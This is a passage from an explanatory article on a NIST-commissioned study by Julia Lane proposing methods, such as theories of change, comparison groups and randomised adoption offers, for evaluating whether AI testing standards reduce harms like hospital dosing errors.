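NIST assumes that standards will increase both innovation and trust, and it paid for a study by Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, of how to check this. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring the effect of standards on those goals. She proposes evaluating standards the way researchers evaluate other interventions, such as social programmes. NIST published the study in January 2026 as a contractor's report, not as its own view.

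Evaluators would begin with a theory of change, an explicit account of how a standard should lead to the result people want. It has five parts, which for a testing standard might look like this:

- inputs, such as the experts' time
- activities, such as drafting and voting
- outputs, meaning the published standard
- outcomes, such as hospitals that compare chatbots on the same figures
- goals, such as fewer dosing errors and justified trust in the products.

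Breaking the process into parts helps explain a failure. If no hospital adopts the standard, Lane notes, it might be because nobody has heard of it, which better publicity could fix, or because it does not suit its purpose, which its writers should have dealt with when they set the goals. A study that counted only dosing errors could not tell these cases apart.

Evaluators would also need a comparison group, because AI changes quickly with or without standards. In a hypothetical example, hospitals that adopt a testing standard cut their dosing errors from 12 to 8 per 1,000 orders, while similar hospitals that do not adopt it go from 11 to 9. The adopters have 4 fewer errors, but the others also have 2 fewer, perhaps because chatbots got better everywhere. The best estimate of the standard's effect is the difference, 2 fewer errors per 1,000 orders.

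That estimate could be biased, because hospitals that adopt a standard early may be better run and might have improved more anyway. Evaluators could avoid this by offering help with adoption to a random half of the hospitals, then comparing all the hospitals offered help with all the others. Suppose 50 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second adopt the standard, and the first group has 0.8 fewer errors per 1,000 orders. The offer raised adoption by 40 percentage points, so among hospitals that adopted because of it, the standard reduced errors by an average of about 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2 per 1,000 orders.

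Spillover is harder to deal with. If a seller improves its chatbot to satisfy the hospitals that follow the standard, it will probably sell the same chatbot to the rest. Errors would then fall in both groups, and the comparison would make the standard look less effective than it is. An international standard makes this worse, since there may be no unaffected group to compare with.

Lane warns that full evaluations can be costly and randomised trials extremely expensive, although studies that use existing data can be quite cheap. For comparison, she cites a planned national AI research resource, for which a federal task force recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of the body that would run it. That is a little over 1 per cent of the proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. She suggests a feasibility study before any evaluation and wants stakeholders involved from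 the beginning.

The evaluation would have to look for harm as well as benefit. Lane points out that governments can use technical standards as trade barriers to protect their own companies from foreign competitors. A testing standard could similarly protect large developers within a country if only they could afford to follow it, so evaluators should count how many small sellers leave the market.

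NIST could apply the same approach to the zero drafts project, which is also an experiment. Dunietz's slides end with the hope of seeing "whether this process can speed up and broaden standards development". Evaluators could compare the time from proposal to publication with that of other SC 42 projects, and count how many contributors had never worked on a standard. Two drafts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the number of new contributors would still be informative.

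Evaluators of the testing standard need to know how hospitals and other buyers test AI before the standard exists. They can still collect that information because NIST has not released the draft, but it will be much harder to reconstruct once sellers start preparing for the new rules.
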